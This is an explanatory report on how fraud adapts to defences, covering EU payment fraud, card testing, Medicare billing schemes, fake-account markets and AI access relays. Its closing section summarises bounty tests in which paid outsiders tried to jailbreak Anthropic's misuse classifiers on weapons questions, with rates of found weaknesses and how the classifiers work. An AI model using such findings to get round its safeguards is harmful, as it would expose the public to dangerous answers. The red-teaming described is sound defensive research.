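
| Fraudulent bank transfers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal manipulated the payer | €1.3 billion | €1.9 billion |
| Other methods | €0.7 billion | €0.65 billion |

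Manipulation therefore accounts for all the growth in transfer fraud and about nine tenths of the increase across all payment methods. Part of this may be displacement, since other methods declined as manipulation grew. But manipulation grew by roughly ten times as much as the other methods fell, so most of the new fraud cannot have been displaced from them. Scammers also found many victims through social networks, and some of these scammers may never have used stolen credentials.

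Customers bear most of the cost of this change. They absorbed about 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38% of losses from card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest that some banks treat any payment that passed strong authentication as authorized by the customer, which would leave a deceived customer without a refund.

### A stable rate and a rising total

Fraud in the area rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, but the fraud rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments because that value grew too. The rate measures the risk to each euro paid, so a defence can keep it from rising while criminals take more money every year.

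The overall rate also hides how much fraud rates differ between payment types, because large business transfers dominate the total value of payments. In 2024, the fraud rate was 0.001% for transfers and 0.033% for cards, although transfers involved almost twice as much fraud in euros.

Fraud rates on instant transfers, which arrive within seconds, fell when measured by value but rose when measured by number of transfers. Over three years, the total value of instant transfers grew by 74% and the value of fraud on them by 59%, so fraud per euro fell by about 9%. The number of instant transfers grew by 98%, but the number of fraudulent ones grew by 175%, so the chance that a transfer was fraudulent rose by about 39%. Criminals were making more fraudulent transfers, for smaller amounts on average.

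Losses are a third measure, separate from the value of fraudulent payments. If a bank recovers the money, the payment still counts as fraud but may no longer count as a loss. The value of card fraud rose by 4% in 2024, while card losses rose by 29%, to €1.329 billion. Fraud and losses showed a similar gap across all payment types, which the authorities interpret as a sign that companies recovered less stolen money than in the previous year. Timing may also have contributed to the gap, because companies sometimes record a loss in a later period than the fraud.

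Newer national figures are mixed. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that Irish losses grew by more than a quarter in 2025. In Austria, payment fraud caused €50.8 million in damage in the first half of 2026, according to the country's central bank (OeNB, 2026). That was 12% more than in the first half of 2025 but 27% less than in the second half of 2025.

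### What a card tester learns

Card testing is the clearest documented case of probing in fraud. Criminals try card details in small or automated transactions to find out which ones work. When they guess the details instead of stealing them, the practice is also called enumeration. Groups also probe health insurers by sending small test claims.

Baisden (2026), in *How card testing can reveal emerging fraud and cyber risks*, describes a tester who attempts a $1 charge. An approval shows that the card is active and unblocked. The tester can then use the card for larger purchases, save it for a later scam or sell it at a higher price. A refusal also helps the tester sort good numbers from bad ones. Baisden manages products at Mastercard, which sells a service that detects card testing.

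An invented example shows how testing card numbers first can save criminals money. Suppose a criminal has 10,000 card numbers, of which 500 still work. Each attempt at a large purchase costs $2 in effort and disposable accounts, and each small test costs 5 cents. Trying every number on a large purchase would cost $20,000. Testing them all first would cost $500, and using the 500 good ones would cost another $1,000. If a defence raised the cost of a test to $1, the total would rise from $1,500 to $11,000, even if the defence blocked no tests.

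An approved $1 payment shows that a card works but not that the bank's detector will accept a $2,000 purchase on it. Card testing therefore supports the prediction that organized groups run small tests before they scale up, but it is weaker evidence that they learn a detector's thresholds.

Tests also help criminals who trade with strangers, because a recent successful test is some evidence that a card number is worth buying. Buyers of guides to unemployment fraud, by contrast, had trouble telling working methods from worthless ones. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes a criminal card shop that removed duplicate records and penalized suppliers who provided them.

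### How networks find the tests

A single test looks much like an ordinary small purchase or a customer's typing mistake. Baisden writes that many card issuers dismiss tests as routine and assume that refusing the payment ends the threat. A fraud model that ranks payments by the amount at stake will also give a $1 charge low priority.

Testers make the pattern harder to notice by spreading their attempts across many merchants. If 5,000 tests are spread evenly across 1,000 shops in an hour, each shop receives only five, which may be too few to trigger its limit on failed payments. The card network handles all 5,000 and can recognize what they have in common. Visa says it uses models to look for coordinated attacks across the whole network instead of at one merchant or bank.

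This fits the prediction that groups spread their activity when defenders judge each account or merchant separately. Pooling data across accounts and merchants removes much of the advantage of spreading out.

Baisden describes an issuer that had treated tests on its corporate cards as isolated events. Wider data showed that criminals were testing several types of card and that some of the cards were later linked to attempted account takeovers. Mastercard says its service has identified more than 5 million tests on cards from 192 countries. It does not say how many of those cards criminals later used, so the number alone does not show how well a test predicts fraud.

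An issuer that finds a tested card can replace it, contact the customer or watch the account more closely. Replacing every tested card would be expensive and would inconvenience many customers whose cards would never have been misused. Baisden recommends concentrating on cards with repeated tests, which are associated with faster and larger fraud.

### How long stolen details wait

Some criminals keep card details long after they have tested them. Visa analysed data from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa concludes that criminals deliberately let the details age until victims and banks stop paying attention, then use them quickly. A bank that watched a tested card for only a month would miss the later fraud.

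The figures do not show that criminals usually wait a year. Visa studied card details that had appeared on the marketplaces, and it describes some large releases as promotions to attract customers. Sellers may give away old cards in these promotions and keep newer ones to sell or use themselves. Cards that criminals used within days and banks then cancelled would have been less likely to appear in a release a year later. The delay is also the time between the attack and the release, and any fraud could have happened before or after the release.

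Visa has since reported in its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) that losses from enumeration attacks were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, while the number of distinct attacks it blocked was 13% higher. If both figures are right, they support the prediction that a defence can reduce harm without stopping criminals from trying. But Visa sells fraud-detection services, credits its own defences for the result, and does not publish the losses in dollars. The rise in blocked attacks could also mean that Visa became better at recognizing them.

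Visa says that attackers are turning to scams as its technical defences improve, and that it identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams in the same six months. It gives no comparable figure for an earlier period, so this does not show that scams increased or that card testers switched to them. The European data are better evidence of an increase, because authorities there collected the same measure from payment companies for three years.

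## Insurance and health-care billing fraud in prosecutions and claims data

Insurance fraud often involves insiders, whereas card thieves mostly work from outside the system they steal from. Insurers can't watch a crash or examine a patient, so they rely on information from drivers, doctors, lawyers and equipment suppliers. A ring that recruits one of these people can file a false claim with genuine paperwork.

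### Staged truck crashes in New Orleans

Federal prosecutors in New Orleans have charged more than 60 people with staging crashes with large trucks. Trucks are attractive targets because US law requires most interstate freight carriers to hold at least $750,000 in liability insurance, far more than most car owners have.

The ring used a driver, known as a "slammer", to hit a truck with a car full of willing passengers. The slammer then left with a "spotter" who had followed in another car, and a passenger claimed to have been driving. Lawyers who had paid for the crash filed injury claims, and some passengers had unnecessary surgery because it raised the value of their claims.

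One of the lawyers, Danny Keating, pleaded guilty in June 2021. He admitted paying $1,000 for each passenger in a truck crash. He had represented 77 people from 31 staged crashes. He settled 17 of these cases for about $1.5 million, an average of roughly $88,000, and kept about $358,000 in fees.

An insurer checking one of these claims would have found a real truck, real damage, a police report and medical records. The ring was easier to recognize by comparing many claims. Lawyers defending trucking companies noticed similar collisions in the same part of the city and connections between passengers in supposedly unrelated crashes. Some participants also cooperated with investigators. A gunman killed one of them, the slammer Cornelius Garrison, in September 2020, days after his indictment.

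### Edited and invented evidence

Fraudsters can use software to fake evidence for a claim without staging a crash or recruiting an accomplice. The British arm of the insurer Allianz reported in 2024 that cases involving images, videos or documents altered with apps had risen by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Without the number of cases, readers can't tell whether they rose from 10 to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. Insurers also count only the forgeries they catch, so better detection would raise the figure even if forgery had not increased.

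A US prosecution involving Medicare, the federal insurance program for elderly and disabled people, gives a more specific example. *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, 2025) describes charges against five people, including two owners and executives of Pakistani marketing companies. They allegedly used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products, then sold the patients' details to laboratories and equipment suppliers. Insurers paid about $418 million of the $703 million in resulting claims. It is unclear from the published account how many of those payments depended on the recordings, and the charges remain allegations.

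### The catheter suppliers

In a scheme involving urinary catheters, by contrast, CMS reported that it stopped over 99% of the payments, worth more than $4.2 billion by July 2024, and expelled 15 suppliers from the program. CMS officials told GAO that suppliers had first billed for catheters to test the payment process, then increased the number and value of their claims.

CMS's *Urinary Catheter Case Study* reports that all 15 suppliers had recently changed owners. The agency noticed the rise in catheter billing in early 2023, and calls from patients were among the first warnings. Its investigators found that patients had not needed or received the catheters and doctors had not ordered them. CMS later replaced hundreds of thousands of patient identification numbers that the suppliers had used.

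The purchases let the group avoid a check on new suppliers. Since 2011, CMS has visited the premises of companies that apply to supply medical equipment and taken their owners' fingerprints, according to GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026). A company that is already enrolled has permission to bill. New owners are supposed to report the change of ownership, but an investigator working for Medicare told GAO that they don't always do so when fraud is involved. In February 2026, CMS stopped enrolling new equipment suppliers for six months, but this doesn't by itself prevent a group from buying one that is already enrolled.

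The test claims probably gave the group a false sense of safety. As with card testing, a paid claim shows that the details work. It can also show that a claim passes the automatic rules, which Medicare applies to each claim separately. But Medicare's fraud models mainly compare a supplier's billing with its own past and with similar suppliers, and a few small claims can't reveal how those models will respond to a sudden surge. The case supports the prediction that organized groups test before they scale up, but it also shows that a successful test can be a poor predictor of what happens when they do.

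GAO calls this kind of surge a "bust-out" scheme, in which a group bills as much as possible before anyone can stop it. CMS responded to the growth of such schemes in 2023 by starting to run some of its models before claims were paid. CMS has no authority to deny an individual claim based on a model's result alone, so it uses the results to act against suppliers. Staff examine medical records for less than 1% of claims.

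### Where the money got through

In June 2025, prosecutors announced charges against 19 people in an investigation called Operation Gold Rush. They allege that an organization based in Russia and elsewhere bought dozens of equipment companies through nominee owners, who held the companies on paper for someone else, and used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans. According to the IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025), the organization kept recruiting owners and buying companies to replace those that law enforcement shut down.

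The prosecution's figures qualify the claim that CMS stopped 99% of the payments:

| Operation Gold Rush, as of June 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claims submitted to Medicare | $10.6 billion |
| Payments Medicare was due to make | $4.45 billion |
| Payments Medicare made | $41 million |
| Payments by supplemental insurers | About $900 million |
| Proceeds seized | $27.7 million |

Supplemental insurers cover the share of a bill that Medicare leaves to the patient, usually 20% for equipment. When CMS suspended a supplier, it kept processing the supplier's claims and withheld only Medicare's share. The claims therefore appeared as approved in the system that supplemental insurers use, and CMS generally didn't tell those insurers about the suspension. The Spokesman-Review reported that one patient's insurer paid 20% of a fraudulent $15,500 bill. CMS began sharing its list of suspended suppliers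 in December 2025.

If Medicare's $4.45 billion was 80% of the approved amount, the patients' share was about $1.1 billion. Medicare and the supplemental insurers would have paid about 17% of the total, with most of that coming from the insurers. Medicare's defence protected its own money but did not stop the supplemental insurers from paying.

The $900 million estimate is uncertain. Private insurers' representatives told GAO they might have lost tens of millions of dollars to the 15 suspended suppliers, but gave no exact amount. Prosecutors counted dozens of companies rather than 15, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 15 suppliers accounted for more than $4 billion of the payments Medicare was due to make. Some insurers had spotted the fraud themselves and withheld payment. Neither estimate has a published method.

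### Insiders and complicit professionals

The catheter organization could submit claims without a doctor's help, but it needed people who could move the money. The Justice Department's *Brooklyn Banker Pleads Guilty to Laundering Proceeds of Medicare Fraud* describes Renat Abramov, a bank relationship manager who used his position to help launder more than $8 million. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to HHS-OIG's *Former Brooklyn Bank Manager Sentenced to Prison for Laundering Proceeds* (2026). Another launderer, Elnar Zarbailov, received 37 months in prison after moving nearly $1.5 million from five of the equipment companies. According to the Justice Department's *New York Business Owner Sentenced to Prison for Using Shell Companies*, the organization opened bank accounts with false sale and registration documents and sometimes worked directly with bank employees.

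*Estonian Money Mule Pleads Guilty in $3 Million Medicare Fraud Laundering Scheme* (McClallen, 2026) describes a courier, Juri Karunas, who received the supplemental insurers' cheques from the companies' nominal owners and shop employees, deposited some and passed others to accomplices. By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged 35 people in the investigation and convicted 16, according to the Justice Department (2026).

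Other schemes used medical professionals to make claims look legitimate. Medicare usually requires a doctor's order for equipment or laboratory tests, so a doctor's signature can be sold. GAO describes a Texas doctor who signed thousands of records and orders for braces and genetic tests, falsely stating that he had diagnosed the patients. He received ten years in prison. In another case, a Florida man whose felony convictions barred him from enrolling as a supplier paid other people to act as the owners of five companies.

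Insiders who know the rules can also choose services with vague rules. One of Medicare's investigation contractors told GAO that skin substitutes, expensive products for treating wounds, attracted fraud because Medicare had not clearly defined when it would cover them. An Arizona couple received more than $600 million from public and private insurers for applying these products unnecessarily, including to wounds that had already healed. They also took kickbacks from a distributor.

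Willing patients also help fraudsters avoid detection. Patients in the catheter case called Medicare because they had received nothing. Someone who takes a kickback or gets a free service has much less reason to complain, so the insurer loses one of its main sources of fraud labels, and the fraudsters don't have to rush claims through before victims notice.

The number of medical professionals prosecutors charge is a poor measure of how many take part in fraud. In the 2025 national enforcement action, 96 of the 324 defendants (30%) were licensed medical professionals. The Justice Department's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) reports 90 of 455 (20%) for the following year. The drop could reflect a change in fraud or only a change in which cases prosecutors brought.

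### Ambulances as taxis

Dialysis patients have their blood cleaned by a machine, usually three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance to take them to treatment only if no other transport would be safe. From 2003 to 2017, it spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million such rides. Rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of patients grew by only 54%. Prosecutors accused some companies of paying patients to ride, rewarding them for recruiting others and altering records to justify the trips.

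*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compares two government responses to ambulance billing fraud, prosecution and prior authorization. Under prior authorization, a company had to submit proof of a patient's medical need and get Medicare's approval before being paid for repeated rides. The requirement began in three states in December 2014 and expanded to six more areas in January 2016. The paper also identifies 43 criminal and 26 civil cases against ambulance operators.

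They used the same difference-in-differences method as the study of the $150,000 loan rule, with monthly data from the country's 94 federal court districts. The results cover the first two years after each measure took effect:

| Measure | Change in Medicare payments | Change in rides |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | −68% | −60% |
| First criminal case in a district | −19% | −24% |
| First civil case in a district | No significant change | No significant change |

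Payments fell immediately after prior authorization began and stayed lower throughout the two years. Medicare had chosen the first three states because they had unusually high numbers of rides, so some decline might have happened anyway. But payments fell almost as much in the second group, where use had been similar to that in the comparison states.

The researchers found no effect on the number of emergency rides, so companies probably did not get around the rule by calling routine trips emergencies. The number of companies providing the routine rides fell by about 25%, but the researchers did not establish whether owners who left the ambulance business moved to another kind of fraud.

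Criminal prosecutions also reduced payments to companies that were not charged. Payments to indicted companies fell almost to zero, but this accounted for only about 15% of the decline in districts with criminal cases. The rest came from uncharged companies, presumably because some became more cautious. Civil cases had no apparent effect, even on the companies they targeted.

### Did patients lose rides they needed?

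A fall in ambulance rides is a saving only if the patients could travel safely without them. Eliason and colleagues found no evidence that prior authorization harmed patients. They could rule out a fall of 0.6% or more in dialysis sessions, and hospital admissions did not rise significantly. The patients who still rode were sicker than earlier riders, which suggests that prior authorization kept out many who did not qualify.

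The evidence is less precise for the patients who had depended most on ambulances. Among those who had taken at least 100 rides, the estimated change in the monthly death rate was close to zero, but the margin of error includes an increase of up to about a quarter.

Medicare approved only 35% of authorization requests in the first year and 57% to 66% in later years. Some of the early refusals probably concerned patients who did not qualify, while others may have gone to honest companies that were still learning what to submit. The study's data did not include the requests. The study also doesn't measure the time honest companies and doctors spent on them, or the inconvenience to a patient who stopped riding but found another way to reach dialysis.

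### How home-health billing spread

Fraud also occurs in home health care, where some nurses and therapists bill for visits that never took place. *The diffusion of health care fraud* (O'Malley, Bubolz and Skinner, 2023) examines how potentially fraudulent billing spread among home health agencies. Between 2002 and 2009, annual home-health billing per Medicare enrollee rose by $2,127 in McAllen, Texas, and by $2,422 in Miami, compared with an average of $289 in regions that the Justice Department had not targeted.

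The researchers suspected that methods spread among agencies that shared patients. An ordinary network map links two agencies if they have a patient in common, so it looks the same whether three agencies all treat one patient or each pair shares a different patient. To preserve this distinction, the researchers kept patients and agencies as separate points on the map and built an index of how widely patients moved among agencies.

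Billing grew faster over the next seven years in regions with a high index in 2002. Within a region, agencies that shared more patients with others tended to increase their spending the following year. O'Malley and colleagues found that the other network measures they tried did not predict high spending across regions in the same way.

The order of events is consistent with agencies learning from one another, much as suspicious pandemic loans followed friendships. But sharing patients could itself be part of the fraud. A recruiter might sell the same patient's details to several agencies, or an owner might move patients between companies they control. In either case, shared patients would predict more billing even if the agencies had learned nothing from one another. The data are better evidence of where investigators should look than of how a method passed between people.

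### Checking first or prosecuting later

The ambulance study strongly favours checking before payment for services like these. A company can document a patient's need for regular transport in advance, and waiting for approval is less dangerous than it would be in an emergency. Eliason and colleagues estimate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion if it had required prior authorization starting in 2003.

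They say lawsuits did less because companies had little chance of being caught and many could not have paid a large penalty. US law allows the government to claim up to three times what it lost to fraud, but a company that has spent the money and owns little else can't pay even the original amount, so the threat of a larger penalty makes no difference to it.

An important limit of the comparison is that companies in every district already faced possible prosecution, so the study measures the effect of an additional case, not the effect of having laws against fraud. Prior authorization also operated under the threat of prosecution. If nobody had punished false medical records, companies might have submitted many more of them.

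An insurer also can't require advance approval for everything. Medicare processes over a billion claims a year, and a complicit doctor can provide the documents a reviewer asks for. Investigators told GAO that fraudsters sometimes switch to another service after CMS discovers a scheme, and that a scheme stopped in one region may reappear in another. A check on one service leaves these people free to continue elsewhere. Prosecution can remove them, and payments to ambulance companies collapsed after the companies were indicted.

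But prosecutors have trouble reaching organizers abroad and recovering money. Seven of the 11 people indicted in Brooklyn in the catheter case were still at large when the charges were announced. The $27.7 million seized by then was about 3% of what Medicare and the supplemental insurers had reportedly paid.

Payment suspensions fall between the two approaches because they hold the money while investigators examine a supplier. At the end of 2025, Medicare was withholding $5.7 billion, according to CMS's *Crushing Fraud Annual Report*. Suspensions are much faster than trials and don't require every honest supplier to seek permission first, but an honest supplier suspended by mistake may go unpaid for months. CMS said its action against the catheter suppliers did not affect legitimate ones. This is plausible for billing so extreme, but smaller anomalies would be harder to judge.

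CMS's savings estimates also support early action. The agency estimates that its fraud investigations prevented $11.9 billion in payments from 2022 to 2024. Suspending suppliers and withdrawing their billing rights accounted for 89% of this, and referrals to law enforcement for only 5%. But most of the total is a projection of what suppliers would have received if they had continued billing. Projecting a year of payments would overstate the savings from stopping a supplier that planned to bill heavily for two months and disappear.

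### What court cases and claims can establish

A prosecution can establish that somebody lied and how the work was divided. Bank records and testimony revealed who controlled the catheter companies, which Medicare's billing data alone could not have shown. Claims data can measure the effect of a policy across thousands of companies, including those that prosecutors never noticed. But claims data can't prove intent, because an unusual bill may come from a sick patient or a careless clerk.

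Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, used prosecutions and claims data to estimate which home-health agencies would have been prosecuted if a strike force, a specialist team of prosecutors and investigators, had operated in their district. They estimated that fraudulent agencies billed about $520 million in 2008, or 3.4% of Medicare's home-health spending.

The nine districts that had strike forces accounted for 40% of all home-health spending but 65% of fraudulent spending. This implies that about 5.5% of spending was fraudulent in those districts and 2% elsewhere, so the government had sent its teams to places where fraud was more common. Fraudulent agencies relied more often on doctors who referred extremely large numbers of patients. The agencies' patients were also healthier than average and received unusually uniform care.

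These signs could help investigators find similar agencies before anyone complains. But the $520 million estimate depends on what prosecutors already knew how to recognize. An agency that varied its records, spread its referrals among several doctors and chose patients who were plausibly ill could be missing from both the court files and the estimate.

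## Controlled tests of detectors and of the trade in fake accounts

By acting as fraudsters themselves, researchers can learn about fraud that court files and claims data miss. They have attacked card-fraud models in laboratories, bought fake accounts from the people who sell them, and paid outsiders to try to break the classifiers that protect AI models. They then know about the attempts that succeeded as well as those the detector caught.

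### Attacking a card-fraud model

Much of the research on fooling machine-learning models comes from image recognition. An attacker there can change any pixel slightly, submit the picture, see the result at once and try again, which is much more freedom than a card thief has.

The bank judges each payment against the card's past use, so the thief has to find a real payment that gets the right score given that history. Lunghi and colleagues consider such payments extremely hard to find, and in some cases none may exist. The thief also can't see some of the values used in the score, such as how much fraud the bank has recently recorded at a shop's terminal.

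Each attempt can also use up a card, sometimes only after an investigator reviews a payment the bank first approved. Slow testing would attract less attention, but the bank may retrain its model before the thief can use the results. Unlimited cards would solve most of these problems, because the thief could use each card once and finish before the model changed. Lunghi and colleagues therefore ask how many cards an attacker would need to be a realistic threat, a question they say research has not yet answered.

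In a later laboratory test, *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) found that an automated attacker with limited knowledge could be effective against two fraud detectors on three datasets. This makes the threat plausible but doesn't show that criminals use such attacks or have the resources to. If a bank trained its models to resist them anyway, the models would tend to be less accurate on ordinary payments.

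### Buying 121,027 Twitter accounts

Field experiments can measure what criminals pay. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. Twitter gave its permission, and the researchers spent more than $5,000, according to Krebs on Security (2013). They obtained 121,027 accounts for 1 to 20 cents each, with a median price of 4 cents. Sellers filled 70% of the orders within a day. Prices hardly changed, which the researchers took as a sign that Twitter was putting little pressure on the sellers.

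Like buyers of guides to unemployment fraud, the researchers ran into dishonest sellers. Eight sellers supplied a total of 3,317 duplicates, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. Sellers also sold about 6% of the accounts to somebody else, typically within five days of the researchers' purchase. To reassure customers, some sellers offered 48 hours of support, during which they would replace accounts that didn't work.

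Twitter's defences at the time mostly reacted to what an account did, such as posting links to spam. Inactive accounts were therefore fairly safe, and sellers could stockpile them. The typical account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one seller's accounts were nearly a year old. Sellers advertised age as an advantage because Twitter wanted stronger evidence before it disabled an older account.

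Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed inactive, catching some through their links to accounts that were sending spam. It suspended 57% of the inactive accounts bought from sellers on the freelance site Fiverr, who took the least care to keep their accounts unconnected, but only 5% of those bought from sellers with their own web stores. This is unusually direct evidence that account linking works against careless groups but much less well against careful ones.

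Small obstacles also raised the price. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, over 50% more than the $30 charged for those without one, even though sellers could easily get past the email check.

### What happened after the accounts were gone

The researchers used the accounts they had bought to build a detector based on regularities that the sellers' software left in account names and in the sign-up process. It recognized 95% of the purchased accounts, and almost all of the matches they sampled and checked by hand were fraudulent. They then ran it on a year of Twitter registrations and found several million suspected fake accounts. In a typical month, the 27 sellers had created 10% to 20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam.

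The 95% figure somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because its patterns were built from the same purchases. The researchers also tested versions trained only on earlier purchases. These kept working for months against some sellers but missed many accounts from others after changes around October and January. Several sellers changed at about the same time, perhaps because they used the same software or resold one another's accounts. Thomas and colleagues did not expect the detector to stay accurate once sellers could respond to it. They used it only on past registrations, which sellers could no longer disguise.

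Twitter then disabled the accounts. Only 0.08% of the suspended users asked for their accounts back, and Twitter judged 93% of these requests to be fraudulent. That implies about six honest users for every 100,000 suspensions, not counting any who never asked for their accounts back.

To see how the sellers coped, the researchers immediately placed new orders with the ten that seemed to have the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received. One large web store stopped selling Twitter accounts for a time. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, of which Twitter had already suspended 54%.

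Advertised prices did not rise noticeably, but the effective price of a working account did, because most of the accounts sold just after the suspensions didn't work. At 4 cents per account, a buyer would have paid about 40 cents for each working account just after the suspensions and about 9 cents two weeks later, ignoring any free replacements. The suspensions therefore raised the effective price about tenfold, but most of that increase disappeared within two weeks. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require making registration more expensive and catching fake accounts as sellers created them.

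### Phone numbers and prices

Requiring a phone number is one way to make registration more expensive. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv, Grier, McCoy and others (2014) tested how well phone verification protected Google accounts. They bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

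Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand phone-verified Google accounts, according to the slides for the study *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. All of the first 2,217 accounts bought for the study worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. If this rate applied to accounts at every price, a buyer would have paid about three times the advertised price for each account that lasted a month.

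During the study, the price of these accounts fell by 30% to 40%. The researchers linked the drop to sellers' use of free internet phone services and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each. The price then returned to its earlier level.

When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the phone company behind about 80% of the earlier accounts supplied only 12%. Some sellers had moved to services the researchers had not seen before, which fits the prediction of displacement. But the higher price suggests the new methods cost more, so the move did not cancel the benefit of Google's action. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and other changes in supply or demand could have contributed.

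The price had also revealed a weakness. A falling market price suggests that fake accounts have become easier to make, even if the defender doesn't yet know how. A defender that counts only the accounts it catches can't easily tell whether abuse has fallen or become harder to detect.

### What a phone check costs now

The University of Cambridge now tracks such prices every day. Its Online Trust and Safety Index covers more than 500 platforms and was the basis for *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*. The index measures the price of one text-message verification, which is an ingredient of a fake account and not a finished one. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives averages for the year to July 2025:

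| Country where the number is registered | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. But high prices in one country protect a platform only if buyers need a number from that country. A Facebook account registered with a cheap Russian number can post about an American election without most readers noticing where the number is from. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the number and its country code, so a foreign number is less useful.

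Prices before elections fit this explanation. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Influence campaigns may have caused the increases, but the researchers can't identify the buyers from prices alone. WhatsApp and Telegram were also among the most expensive platforms, at $1.02 and $0.89 per verification. The average was about 10 cents for X and Instagram and 12 cents for Amazon.

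As in the Twitter study, the listed price can hide large differences in quality. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If buyers had to pay for failures, the first seller would need to charge less than a quarter of the second seller's price to be the better deal. The team says much of the difference comes from whether the seller uses real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to block.

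The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index covers only a few of the 17 sellers its team identified, chosen from the largest that publish comparable data, according to its *Methodology*. Its averages give more weight to offers with more stock, so they describe what sellers have available, which may differ from what people buy. Well-funded state groups may also have their own supply of numbers and never use this market.

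Sellers offer verifications for OpenAI, among other platforms. But OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says the company no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, only to create a first API key, which lets software use its models directly. The phone check therefore adds nothing to the price of a ChatGPT account, and any deterrent has to come from other checks.

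### Buying AI access from a middleman

Instead of getting an account, some people buy access to a model from a relay, a service that passes customers' requests on to AI providers. Well-known relays disclose how they do this, but others are more like the sellers of Twitter accounts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied 17 relays that hid their sources and offered access in countries where the providers don't. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by publication. The customers were not necessarily criminals, since researchers had used these relays for 187 academic papers, often from places such as China where they couldn't buy official access.

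Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services to see whether customers received the model they had paid for. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed an identity test that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, a Google model scored 84% through the official service but about 37% through each of the three.

A price below the official rate may be a warning sign that a relay's answers will differ from the official model's. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that undercut official prices gave noticeably different answers from the official model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The relays were not a random sample, and several results changed in a repeat test 11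 to 18 days later. Five relays also reported thousands more units of input text than the official service did for identical requests.

An organized group that buys cheap access therefore risks getting a weaker model or paying for text it never sent. These risks raise the real price of evading an AI provider's account checks, just as suspended accounts raised the real price for buyers on the Twitter market.

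### Paying people to break a misuse classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its misuse classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) invited outsiders to try to get Claude to answer eight prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

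The comparison covered four versions of the system. The oldest evaluated the user's request and the model's answer separately, while the three newer ones evaluated them together. The table shows how much computation each version used relative to the oldest.

| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Refusals in real use | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
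| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Joint check | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Joint check in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newest version needs little extra computing because its first stage reuses calculations Claude already made while writing its answer. This stage checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computing, and the system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two stages' errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, which helps explain why combining the scores worked well.

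Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version. They found only one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got all eight questions answered in the required detail. Four attacks had done this against the oldest version, after an average of 27 hours each, and one did it against the first joint check, after 100 hours.

Testers found too few weaknesses to rank the versions firmly. If the newest version had been no better than the oldest, they would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between tests, and the versions protected different Claude models. The reductions in computation are much more certain than the improvement in security.

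False refusals are also hard to measure exactly. The newest version flagged 0.05% of requests in December 2025. Some of these may have been harmful, but most were probably harmless because harmful requests are so rare. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which refused 0.38% of requests, about eight times the rate, and added 23% to the cost of running the model.

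Anthropic also tested individual classifiers on a fixed collection of about 7,000 past attacks. The best version of the low-compute first-stage check let through about 1.4% of them. Such a figure measures how well a defence handles known methods, but the people behind these attacks could not respond to the new check. The bounty test is harder because people can change their approach after each failure.

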